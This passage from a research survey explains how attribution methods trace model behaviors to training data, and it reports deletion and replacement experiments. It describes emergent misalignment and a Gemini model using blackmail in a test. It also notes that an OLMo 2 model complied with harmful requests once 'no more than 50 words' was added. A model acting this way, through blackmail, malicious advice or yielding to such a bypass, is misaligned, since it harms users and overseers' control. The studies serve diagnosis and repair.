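Comparing with the best available option is closer to what people mean when they say a company should have done better, but somebody has to decide what "best" covers. The smaller network removes the flattery but would probably make the assistant worse at everything else. Wever and colleagues also show that this kind of comparison can change the ranking. When they compared one language model's chosen settings with the defaults, the learning rate got most of the credit. When they asked what the best tuning of each setting could achieve, momentum, which controls how far earlier updates carry over into later ones,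 mattered just as much.

Choosing the comparison at random can bring in alternatives that nobody would consider. When Merrick and Taly explained an income prediction this way for a person with no capital gains, nearly all of the attribution went to capital gains, because a number drawn at random is almost never exactly zero. Yet over 90% of the people in the dataset had no capital gains either. Similarly, most architectures drawn at random from all possible ones would be networks that nobody would build.

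A neutral baseline may not exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges this for input features, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that neutral baselines are rare for tabular data. Researchers who study the actions of AI agents also have to choose a baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists random actions, the actions of a fixed reference policy, and what the same agent would usually do as possible baselines, and uses the last in training.

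### Normal alternatives

People seldom notice that they are choosing a baseline, because some alternatives come to mind more easily than others. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, built this tendency into a definition of causation by considering only alternatives more normal than what actually happened. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, allowed alternatives at least as normal as what happened, and also ranked causes. For each cause, they looked for the most normal situation in which changing it would have prevented the outcome, and ranked the cause higher the more normal that situation was.

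A lit match and oxygen are both necessary for a fire. The match counts as the cause because rooms normally contain oxygen but not lit matches. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen also counts as a cause.

Their account also fits an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrators may take but professors may not. A professor and an administrator each take one, and the receptionist then has none left when she needs to write down a message. Both acts were necessary for the problem to occur. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the administrator. In a later study where the professor was also allowed to take pens, ratings of the administrator went up, although the administrator had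 acted the same way.

In the pure case, the definition would probably single out the ratings. A company expects accurate ratings from its raters, so a world with corrected ratings is more normal than the actual one. If nearly every company uses a large network, a world with a small one is less normal than the actual one, so the definition does not count the architecture as a cause at all. The architecture is still a but-for cause, because replacing it would remove the flattery.

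Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the facts about what would happen under each change are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, but that judgments about which event was the cause depend partly on norms. They think this dependence is appropriate because such judgments help people find something to correct. They also observe that the relevant norm must be known before anyone judges the cause. A rule against taking pens therefore qualifies, but a rule against causing problems does not, because applying it requires already knowing the cause.

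Normality is a good description of how people pick out causes, but a poor baseline for measuring contributions. "Normal" can mean common, permitted or working properly. The last two meanings include a judgment about conduct, which brings blame back into the causal question. What is common depends on what other companies do, so once every company uses flattering ratings, those ratings could stop counting as a cause.

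### Relative or arbitrary?

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) notes that researchers set up the Shapley calculation in ways that give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". To fix this, the paper proposes a version with an explicit baseline and proves a new uniqueness result for it.

Merrick and Taly treat the baseline as part of the question. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, a student may want to know why it did not get an A−, and the right comparison is with essays that did. They tested this on a model that scores loan applicants by their risk of default. A rejected applicant's income and credit score contributed nothing when the baseline was all applicants, but each contributed 0.02 to a score of 0.28 when the baseline was accepted applicants. Both answers are correct, but the applicant presumably cares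 about the comparison with accepted applicants.

On this view, a share that depends on a baseline is relative, as speed is, but not arbitrary. This is a good reply, because "hard optimization contributed 20 points compared with imitation" and "hard optimization contributed 10 points compared with early stopping" don't contradict each other, and people can argue about which comparison is relevant. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about defaults, which a lawyer would have to defend in court.

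Averaging over several baselines still requires someone to choose which to include and how much weight each gets. An average can also mislead. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average contribution because its positive and negative contributions canceled out, yet it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

The reply works better for differences than for shares. Stating the baseline makes clear what the 50-point drop from 80% to 30% means, but dividing each interaction equally is still an assumption. Ranking the factors also requires replacements of comparable size. Imitation is a bigger departure from hard optimization than early stopping is, but we have no scale for comparing either with correcting a file of ratings or shrinking a network. The objective's 20 points and the data's 35 might therefore reflect a small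 change to the objective and a large change to the data. A team choosing a repair can avoid this problem by using the replacements it could make in practice, but then it needs only the but-for drops, not the shares.

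## What do data-attribution methods measure?

Data-attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples changed a model's behavior. A company could use them to look for the ratings that led an assistant to flatter users. These methods mostly don't require choosing a baseline, because an engineer can delete a training example without replacing it.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a framework that fits most of these methods. Each training example has an importance, normally 1, which multiplies its loss during training. An importance of 0 deletes the example. A learning algorithm turns the full list of importances into a trained model, and a measurement turns the model into a number, such as its loss on one test question. Data attribution predicts how that number would change if the importances changed. The learning algorithm includes everything else about training,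 such as the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the network's weights) and settings like the learning rate, and it stays fixed.

### Leaving one example out

Leave-one-out retraining applies the but-for test to a single training example. An engineer retrains the model without that example, changes nothing else, and compares the two models. Each example requires its own training run, which makes the method impractical for a large language model.

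Training twice on the same data can produce different models by chance, which complicates the comparison. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish between how new models would behave on average without the example and how one particular model would have behaved without it. To study a particular model, they fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model.

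Leave-one-out also has the but-for test's weakness with redundant causes, so the spring and autumn batches of faulty ratings would both score zero. In a file of ten thousand similar ratings, each one could score close to zero even if together they caused all the flattery.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to reduce an example's importance very slightly, calculate how the finished model's weights would shift, and then calculate how that shift would change the loss on a test question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

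I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

z is the training example and q is the test question. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how fast the loss would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the test question. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into how far they would move before the effect of the rest of the data balanced the push. The ᵀ means that we multiply ∇L(q) and H⁻¹∇L(z) entry by entry and add up the products. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in the test loss from deleting z.

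A model with one weight shows how this works. Suppose that a reward model's only weight, θ, is the number of extra points it predicts for answers that agree with the user. In five ratings, agreeing answers received 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 extra points. The objective is the average squared error, so training sets θ to the average of the ratings, which is 2. An accurate rater would give no extra points for agreement, so we measure the harm as θ², which is 4. To estimate how much the rating of 6 contributed, we need three numbers:

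gradient for the rating: 2 × (2 − 6) = −8

gradient for the test question: 2 × 2 = 4

Hessian: 2, so its inverse is 1/2.

The influence is 4 × 1/2 × (−8) = −16. Dividing by the five ratings gives −3.2, so the formula predicts that deleting the rating would reduce the harm from 4 to 0.8. Actually deleting it leaves four ratings with an average of 1, which reduces the harm to 1. The prediction is slightly off because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line.

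Errors are likely to be larger in neural networks. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, engineers rarely train networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. With the usual repairs, the formula no longer estimates exactly the leave-one-out effect. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, since a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns. Methods called K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer, and cruder methods leave it out.

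Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids this formula by working backward through every step of the training run to calculate how the test loss changes with each example's importance. It finds the exact slope, but using that slope to predict the effect of removing an example entirely is still an approximation. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes in importance cause small changes in the slope. Many standard procedures need to be changed to meet this condition.

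### Scores from many subsets

Datamodels use many deletions instead of one. Engineers train models on random subsets of the data, record how each model behaves, and fit a simple formula that predicts the behavior from the list of included examples. A linear datamodel gives each example one coefficient and predicts the behavior by adding a constant to the sum of the included examples' coefficients.

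Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, scores each training example by its Shapley value, treating the examples as players in a game whose payoff is the model's performance.

Two variants of the pure case show how these scores differ from leave-one-out. Hard optimization and the large network are always present in both. One variant has the redundant spring and autumn batches, and the other has separate files for short and long answers, where the flattery requires both files.

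| | Either batch is enough | Both files are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither, one, both | 0%, 80%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 80% |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 80 |
| Linear datamodel coefficient of each | 40 | 40 |
| Data Shapley value of each | 40 | 40 |

The coefficients assume that a coin toss decides whether each batch or file is included, which makes them equal to the Banzhaf values. These equal the Shapley values when there are only two players.

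Like the NESS test, Data Shapley and the datamodel detect the redundant batches that leave-one-out misses. If adding data never lowers the rate, an example is a NESS cause when it raises the rate past a threshold in at least one subset. If adding data can lower the rate, positive and negative effects may cancel, so a cause's average effect can be zero.

Averaging makes the two variants indistinguishable. An engineer cannot tell from two scores of 40 whether deleting one batch would remove all of the flattery or none. The linear datamodel's predictions are also wrong for the full data. When either batch alone is enough to cause the flattery, the best fit is a constant of 20 plus 40 for each batch, which predicts a rate of 100% with both batches, although the true rate is 80%.

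Both approaches require many training runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models, so researchers who study language models mostly use influence functions or substitutes that need less computation.

### The choices that stay fixed

In the example with five ratings, the rating of 6 matters because squaring gives large errors a disproportionate effect. If the objective is the average absolute error instead, training sets θ to the median rating, which is 1 with or without the rating of 6. The table shows the harm, θ², in all four cases.

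| | Squared errors | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| With the rating of 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Without it | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out effect of the rating is 3 points under squared errors and zero under absolute errors. Changing the objective while keeping the rating also removes 3 points, so the extra harm requires both the rating and the objective. A data-attribution method applied to the actual training run would assign all 3 points to the rating because it never changes the objective, while an "objective-attribution" method that never changed the data would assign the same 3 points to the squared errors.

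Data Shapley builds this omission into how it assigns credit. Its efficiency axiom requires the examples' values to add up to the difference in score between the model trained on all the data and the model trained on none. Only examples are players, so the data receive the whole difference by construction. In the mixed case, if hard optimization and the large network stay fixed, the data receive their full but-for drop of 70 points, compared with 35 when the objective and the architecture were also players.

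A high score can show that some examples mattered more than others under the objective and architecture used, which is usually what an engineer cleaning a dataset needs to know. It cannot show that the data mattered more than the objective, because the method cannot score the objective. Comparing the two requires a method such as Extended Shapley, which also treats the algorithm as a player.

Researchers could also vary other training choices. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of backward calculation as MAGIC to choose a learning rate for every training step. But its results are changes in loss per unit of learning rate, while MAGIC's are changes in loss per unit of importance, so the two have no common unit.

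All of these methods also need a list of examples that exists before training. Reinforcement learning has no such list, because the model generates much of its training data as it learns.

### Accuracy on language models

The standard test of a data-attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers delete many random subsets of the data, retrain after each deletion, and calculate the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the actual results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the results perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

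MAGIC comes close to 1. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on instructions and answers, with random subsets of 1% of the data deleted. MAGIC scored 0.97, while two leading earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. Its predictions were less accurate for larger deletions, such as 20% of the data. Each test question also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by combining several test questions in one backward pass. They have tried the method on a language model with 92 million weights.

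These scores don't show that MAGIC can predict the deletion that matters most for flattery. MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting a group by adding up its members' influences, as Chen and colleagues explain. If the spring and autumn batches are redundant, each may have an influence near zero, so the prediction for deleting both is also near zero, even though deleting both would remove the flattery. Random subsets of 1% hardly ever contain all the examples of one kind, so they don't test this case.

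Methods that follow the training run need less computation but are less accurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested them on a narrower but-for question, which was what would have happened if one example had been missing from a single update. Earlier formulas assumed the simplest optimizer, but engineers train nearly all language models with AdamW, which rescales updates using past gradients. When they accounted for AdamW, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. The errors were larger at higher learning rates and for updates followed by more training.

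Other researchers check whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and one on the same text without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each test item that only the fully trained model got right, they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences. With the best method, up to 86% of these sentences contained the relevant pattern for phrases like "there are few cars". The figure was only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

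A low figure doesn't always mean the method failed. For example, when the model had learned that Paris is the capital of France, many top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, because models also learn facts from how often names appear. But they warn that influence functions can lead to "unwarranted blame" when they identify the wrong data.

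Redundancy can also make attribution methods less accurate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, an old search method that only matches words, did well throughout.

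Yu and colleagues blame these methods' averaging over all the words in a document, which gives too little weight to the few that matter. They also blame the standard loss, whose gradient for each word contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the word. If p is 0.99, this factor makes the word's gradient a hundred times smaller. When they used a loss without this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words, the success rates of six methods rose by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

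The results also reflect a mismatch between two tests of causation. If 50 documents state a fact, deleting one should make almost no difference, so a perfect leave-one-out method would give each document a score near zero. Yet Yu and colleagues count all 50 as correct answers, much as the NESS test would. A method can therefore fail their benchmark because it measures but-for causation accurately. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since the new loss also helped when they deleted documents and retrained the model.

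### Influence on a concept

Standard influence functions explain a model's loss on one answer, which may be about several things. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, mentioning identity checks and privacy. When they grouped the training data by topic, standard influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms and tax relief highest, though these had little to do with the model's malice.

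Their alternative changes the outcome that the method explains. Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. Concept Influence measures how strongly the model's activations point in that direction, and uses the gradient of this quantity in place of the gradient of the test loss:

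I(z) = ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where f(q) is the strength of the trait while the model processes the test question. The rest of the formula is the same, so Concept Influence still estimates a but-for effect, but on an internal activation. How much it explains about behavior depends on how well the direction represents the trait. For the answer about revenge, it ranked topics such as conspiracy theories and criminality highest. In retraining tests, it generally identified the examples that made models malicious better than standard influence functions did.

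The method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about as long as standard influence functions, which took 1,161. Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that need neither the Hessian nor gradients. Projection Difference compares the trait's strength in the training answer with its strength in the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning, and took 142 seconds. Vector Filter measures only the trait's strength in the training answer, and took 57 seconds. If the original model already flatters, another flattering example may teach it little, but Vector Filter still gives that example a high score. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that neither shortcut accounts for the effect of deleting an example.

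Li and colleagues also score training examples by similarity. For each training example and each harmful answer, they record the network's internal state just before the answer begins and the direction in which that state would have to change to produce the answer. Training examples whose records closely match those of the harmful answer score highest. When they planted harmful examples in the training data of Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the top ten results were planted examples. The figure was 0.1% for standard influence functions and 90% for LESS, the best of the other methods.

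Similarity scores are excellent for detection, but they do not measure how much an example changed the model. A text that the model never saw in training might also score high. Similarity can suggest which data to test, and retraining can then show whether those data made a difference.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studies the effect of adding an example instead of deleting one. The method takes one further training step on the example and measures how that changes a simple model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses requests. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the simple model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy. Always giving the more common answer would have achieved 68.0%, so the simple model's explanations are suggestive at best.

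### Skipping a stage of training

Companies usually train a model in stages, for example on web text first, then on example answers, then on ratings. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the final model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had not happened. They define the effect of a stage S as

τ(S) = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S),

where θ is the final model's weights, "θ without S" is the weights it would have had if training had skipped the stage, and γ measures performance on a test case x. This is a but-for test of a whole stage.

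The method avoids retraining by starting with the difference that a single update made to the weights and calculating how later updates would have enlarged or reduced it. For a model with one weight and a simple optimizer, each later update multiplies the difference by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss. Suppose an update moved the weight by 0.5 and η is 0.1. If H is 2, each later update multiplies the difference by 0.8, leaving 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 after three updates. If H is −2, meaning the loss curves downward, the factor is 1.2 and the difference grows to 0.864 after three updates. The full method uses matrices that also account for momentum and for weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Multiplying the final difference by the slope of γ gives the effect on performance.

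The estimated effect of a stage is the sum of the estimates for its updates, which leaves out interactions between the updates. If flattery requires two of the stages, adding their separate effects would also count the same 80 points twice.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ × L × D² × e^(2ηΛR).

D is the total size of the stage's updates, L depends on how curved the loss and the performance measure are, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and R is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Because R is in the exponent, the limit is much looser for early stages. If 2ηΛ were 0.001, the last factor would be about 2.7 with 1,000 steps remaining and about 22,000 with 10,000 remaining.

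They checked the estimates by retraining three models with each stage skipped. One model identified blond hair in CelebA's photographs of faces, another identified toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset, and the third identified enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The table shows the correlations between estimated and actual effects.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
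| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On CelebA, the earliest stage was the hardest to estimate, which is consistent with the limit. On the X-rays, the last stage was the hardest, which is possible because the limit gives only the largest error that could occur. The correlations are of little use for comparing stages, because Zhang and colleagues calculated each one across test cases within a single stage, and a correlation stays the same even if every estimate for that stage is twice as large as it should be.

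Each training stage also combines several causes. Skipping the training on ratings removes the ratings, the objective and the optimizer settings together, so the score measures only their combined effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training on handwritten digits, and the scores of the later steps fell because their updates were smaller. Their method covers a simple optimizer with momentum but not AdamW, and they leave open whether it can be used on large models.

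Zhang and colleagues call their scores "accountability", although the scores measure only causal effects. They warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, since a stage can reflect many earlier choices about data collection, labeling and infrastructure.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Closest test | Detects redundant NESS causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
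| Leave-one-out | One example | Other data, objective, architecture | But-for | No |
| Influence functions and MAGIC | One example's importance, slightly | Other data, objective, architecture | Estimate of but-for | Usually not |
| Concept Influence | One example's importance, slightly | Other data, objective, architecture | Estimate of but-for, for an internal activation | Usually not |
| Datamodels | Random subsets of the data | Objective, architecture | Banzhaf value, if coin tosses choose the subsets | Yes, unless effects cancel |
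| Data Shapley | All subsets of the data | Objective, architecture | Shapley value, with only examples as players | Yes, unless effects cancel |
| Similarity scores | Nothing | Everything | None | Often, but also finds texts that had no effect |
| Stage-level score | All updates in one stage | Data and settings of the other stages | Estimate of but-for, for a bundle of causes | No |

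## Does removing the blamed data remove the behavior?

Most data-attribution scores predict how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data. To check these predictions, engineers can delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model from the same starting point and measure the behavior again. They also need a comparison model trained after deleting the same number of examples at random, because any deletion shortens training and may weaken the behavior by itself. Instead of deleting the high-scoring examples, they can relabel them or train only on them.

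If deleting the high-scoring part of the data removes the behavior, that part was a but-for cause. If training on that part alone produces the behavior, it was sufficient, given the objective, the architecture and the starting weights. Data can be sufficient without being a but-for cause. For example, the spring and autumn batches of ratings are redundant, so either batch alone would produce the behavior, and deleting only one would not remove it.

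### Emergent misalignment

Researchers often run these tests on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original 2025 finding, a language model further trained on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects other than programming, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has a similar effect. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because the researchers know which examples are bad.

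Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each combining sound examples with an equal number that contained abnormal opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in math problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and had another language model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. Deleting the examples with the highest attribution scores substantially lowered the rating in every case. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples.

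Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can be the main source of misalignment. But the selected examples are worse than the full dataset, and they also exclude its sound half, which may have held the misalignment rating down.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They repeated each deletion 12 times with different random seeds.

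| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% deleted | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% deleted | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% deleted | almost 55% |

The most influential fifth of the data therefore had a but-for effect of only about 5 points, probably because the examples are redundant. A random 5% of them (295 examples) produced at least as much misalignment as the whole set, and deleting a fifth still leaves 4,720, which is 16 times as many.

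The scores were still informative. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. A deletion test alone would have made these differences look much smaller.

The least influential examples of bad advice are harder to classify. Deleting them from the full dataset raised the rate of misalignment, so they had been reducing it there, yet a model trained only on them still became misaligned. A single score per example cannot represent both effects.

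The scores also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues calculated scores with several Qwen and Llama models and used them to delete data before training OLMo. This generally worked less well than using OLMo's own scores. For car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Between runs of the same model it was 0.75 to 0.85. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the network that learns from it.

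### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

Planted examples may be easier to find than the faults in ordinary datasets. Kowal and colleagues also tested their methods on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8.

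A more serious fault appeared in OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the individual answers it uses in training. The fault arose during preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one marked as better. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri give the example of a request to spread false information about a competitor. Before this stage, the 7B model refused. Afterward it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words".

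They collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference in the network's activations between complying and refusing. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the favored and the rejected answer matched this average. In the top pairs, the request was harmful, the favored answer complied, and the rejected one refused. The table shows how much each change to the data reduced harmful answers to 120 real users' requests of the same form.

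| Change before retraining | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Deleting the pairs did not noticeably reduce performance in math or instruction following, while swapping their labels slightly reduced math performance. The probe also did better than an AI judge and a gradient-based method when 30,000 pairs were deleted, but not at the smallest deletion tested.

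This is the best evidence so far that engineers can trace a naturally occurring fault to particular data. But the three percentages don't measure the same contribution. Deletion removes 8% of the pairs. Swapping also trains the model to refuse those requests, so its effect includes the effect of that training. The third change, dropping the answers from four of the 20 language models, probably removed far more data. If each model had supplied the same number of answers, it would delete about 37% of the pairs.

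The labels came from GPT-4o, which graded several models' answers to each prompt, and the highest-graded answer became the favored one. Deleting the bad pairs repairs this model, but the next dataset may have the same fault unless the grading changes. The 63% figure also doesn't rule out the objective as a cause, because the objective was the same in every run.

### Deletions that did no better than chance

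Rosser and Lee (2026), writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, had much less success. They started from an OLMo 3 model that had already been trained on web text, then on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 used to turn it into an assistant, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

They studied seven behaviors, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the documents for each behavior with an AI judge, a probe, other activation-based scores and EK-FAC. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviors, no method did clearly better than random deletion; the main exception was refusal.

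Only about 50 of the documents (0.2%) use "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 documents chosen for this behavior did not make the model call feelings valid any less often.

The methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted the source of the behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to delete half of the total.

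| Method | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

Random deletion removed half the bad advice but reduced misalignment by only a quarter, another sign that the bad examples are partly redundant. The activation method left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did but only half as much misalignment, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that bad examples differ in strength.

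Rosser and Lee then trained the starting model on coding problems alone. Every behavior except refusal appeared, though bold type and comments about feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. Refusal appeared too when they trained on the coding problems plus the documents that ranked highest for refusal. Coding problems contain little about politics or feelings, so the starting model probably already had many of these habits and needed only some training as an assistant to show them.

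Another check supports this. The starting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after training, so part of the apparent change in its opinions and manners was a change in how often it answered. Rosser and Lee compared only the usable answers, and separately tried starting the model's reasoning with "Okay". Some behaviors then no longer differed from the trained model's, but a reasonable gap remained for bold type, refusal and comments about feelings.

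Soon after the study appeared, one reader called its title mildly misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work doesn't address filtering the web text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Another reader disputed the most surprising experiment, in which removing bold type from training documents had not reduced bold type in the model's answers. In this reader's quick replication, removing bold type from the right documents did reduce it. The starting model in the replication also used bold type in 69% of answers, compared with apparently 29% in the original study. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, so the question remains open.

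Even without the result on bold type, the study shows that deletion can fail across several behaviors and methods. Its conclusion is weaker for behaviors that the starting model already had, because no method could have found their source in the 25,000 documents. The failure is harder to explain for comments about feelings, which Rosser and Lee think this training did teach. When they repeated the experiment starting from a model that had not gone through the second stage, deleting 10% of the documents was somewhat more effective at reducing these comments.

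### Why a deletion can fail

A behavior may persist after the blamed data is deleted for at least three reasons. The data may be redundant, so the remaining examples are enough to produce the behavior. The scores may be poor, so the engineer deleted the wrong examples. Or the behavior may come from something other than the scored data, such as the starting weights or the objective. The deletion test gives the same result in all three cases, but other experiments can distinguish them.

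| Experiment | Redundant data | Poor scores | Cause outside the scored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on only the top-scoring part, and on an equally large random part | The top part has more effect | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Keep the prompts but replace all the answers with ones from a source without the behavior | Behavior disappears | Behavior disappears | Behavior remains |

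The first experiment can also show no difference when the scores are good but all the examples contribute equally. Planting a known source, as Rosser and Lee did, helps rule out bad scores, but a method that detects reckless financial advice could still miss a weak tendency spread over thousands of ordinary answers.

If training on a small random sample produces the behavior, the result doesn't show whether the examples are redundant or any data would bring out a habit the model already had. Rosser and Lee's coding experiment has this ambiguity, and they acknowledge that the coding answers might contain faint traces of the other behaviors.

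Replacing all the answers can also mislead, because new answers that train the model to do the opposite can suppress a habit that came from the starting weights. Engineers should therefore try replacements from several sources.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

In a 2026 research update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind used replacement to study three behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes questions whether the year is 2026, uses blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

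Researchers trained the same Gemini starting model on different answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted. With OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models, both largely disappeared. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect, so the reduction probably isn't specific to OLMo's answers. Since the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, the answers were a but-for cause of both habits.

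Negative emotion differed from the other two habits. It fell when the team used OLMo's prompts instead of Gemini's usual training data, and it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. Without the replacement experiment, filtering might have seemed to fail in the same way for all three habits.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible for each behavior. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. The habit appeared when these prompts had Gemini's answers and the rest had OLMo's, but not when the answers were swapped. However, deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. The 540 prompts that involved role-play gave the same results for blackmail.

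Deletion and replacement therefore lead to different conclusions about whether these prompts were a but-for cause. The team's explanation is that related behavior in the remaining Gemini answers makes up for the deleted ones. OLMo's answers may also have actively trained the model to accept the date. Either way, deleting data also means choosing a baseline, because "without these answers" can mean with nothing in their place or with another model's answers.

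Blackmail also had many redundant sources. In mixtures that otherwise used OLMo's answers, using Gemini's answers for various small sets of prompts increased blackmail. One of these sets had only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total.

### Searching the pretraining data

If a habit was already present in the starting model, the next thing to examine is the text that model learned from. Vetter and colleagues tried this for emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, some of which respond to a recognizable theme. They looked for features that were stronger in misaligned models than in well-behaved ones, then tested whether artificially strengthening a feature would make a well-behaved model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature connected with "uncensored" and "evil" personas produced misaligned answers 62% of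 the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

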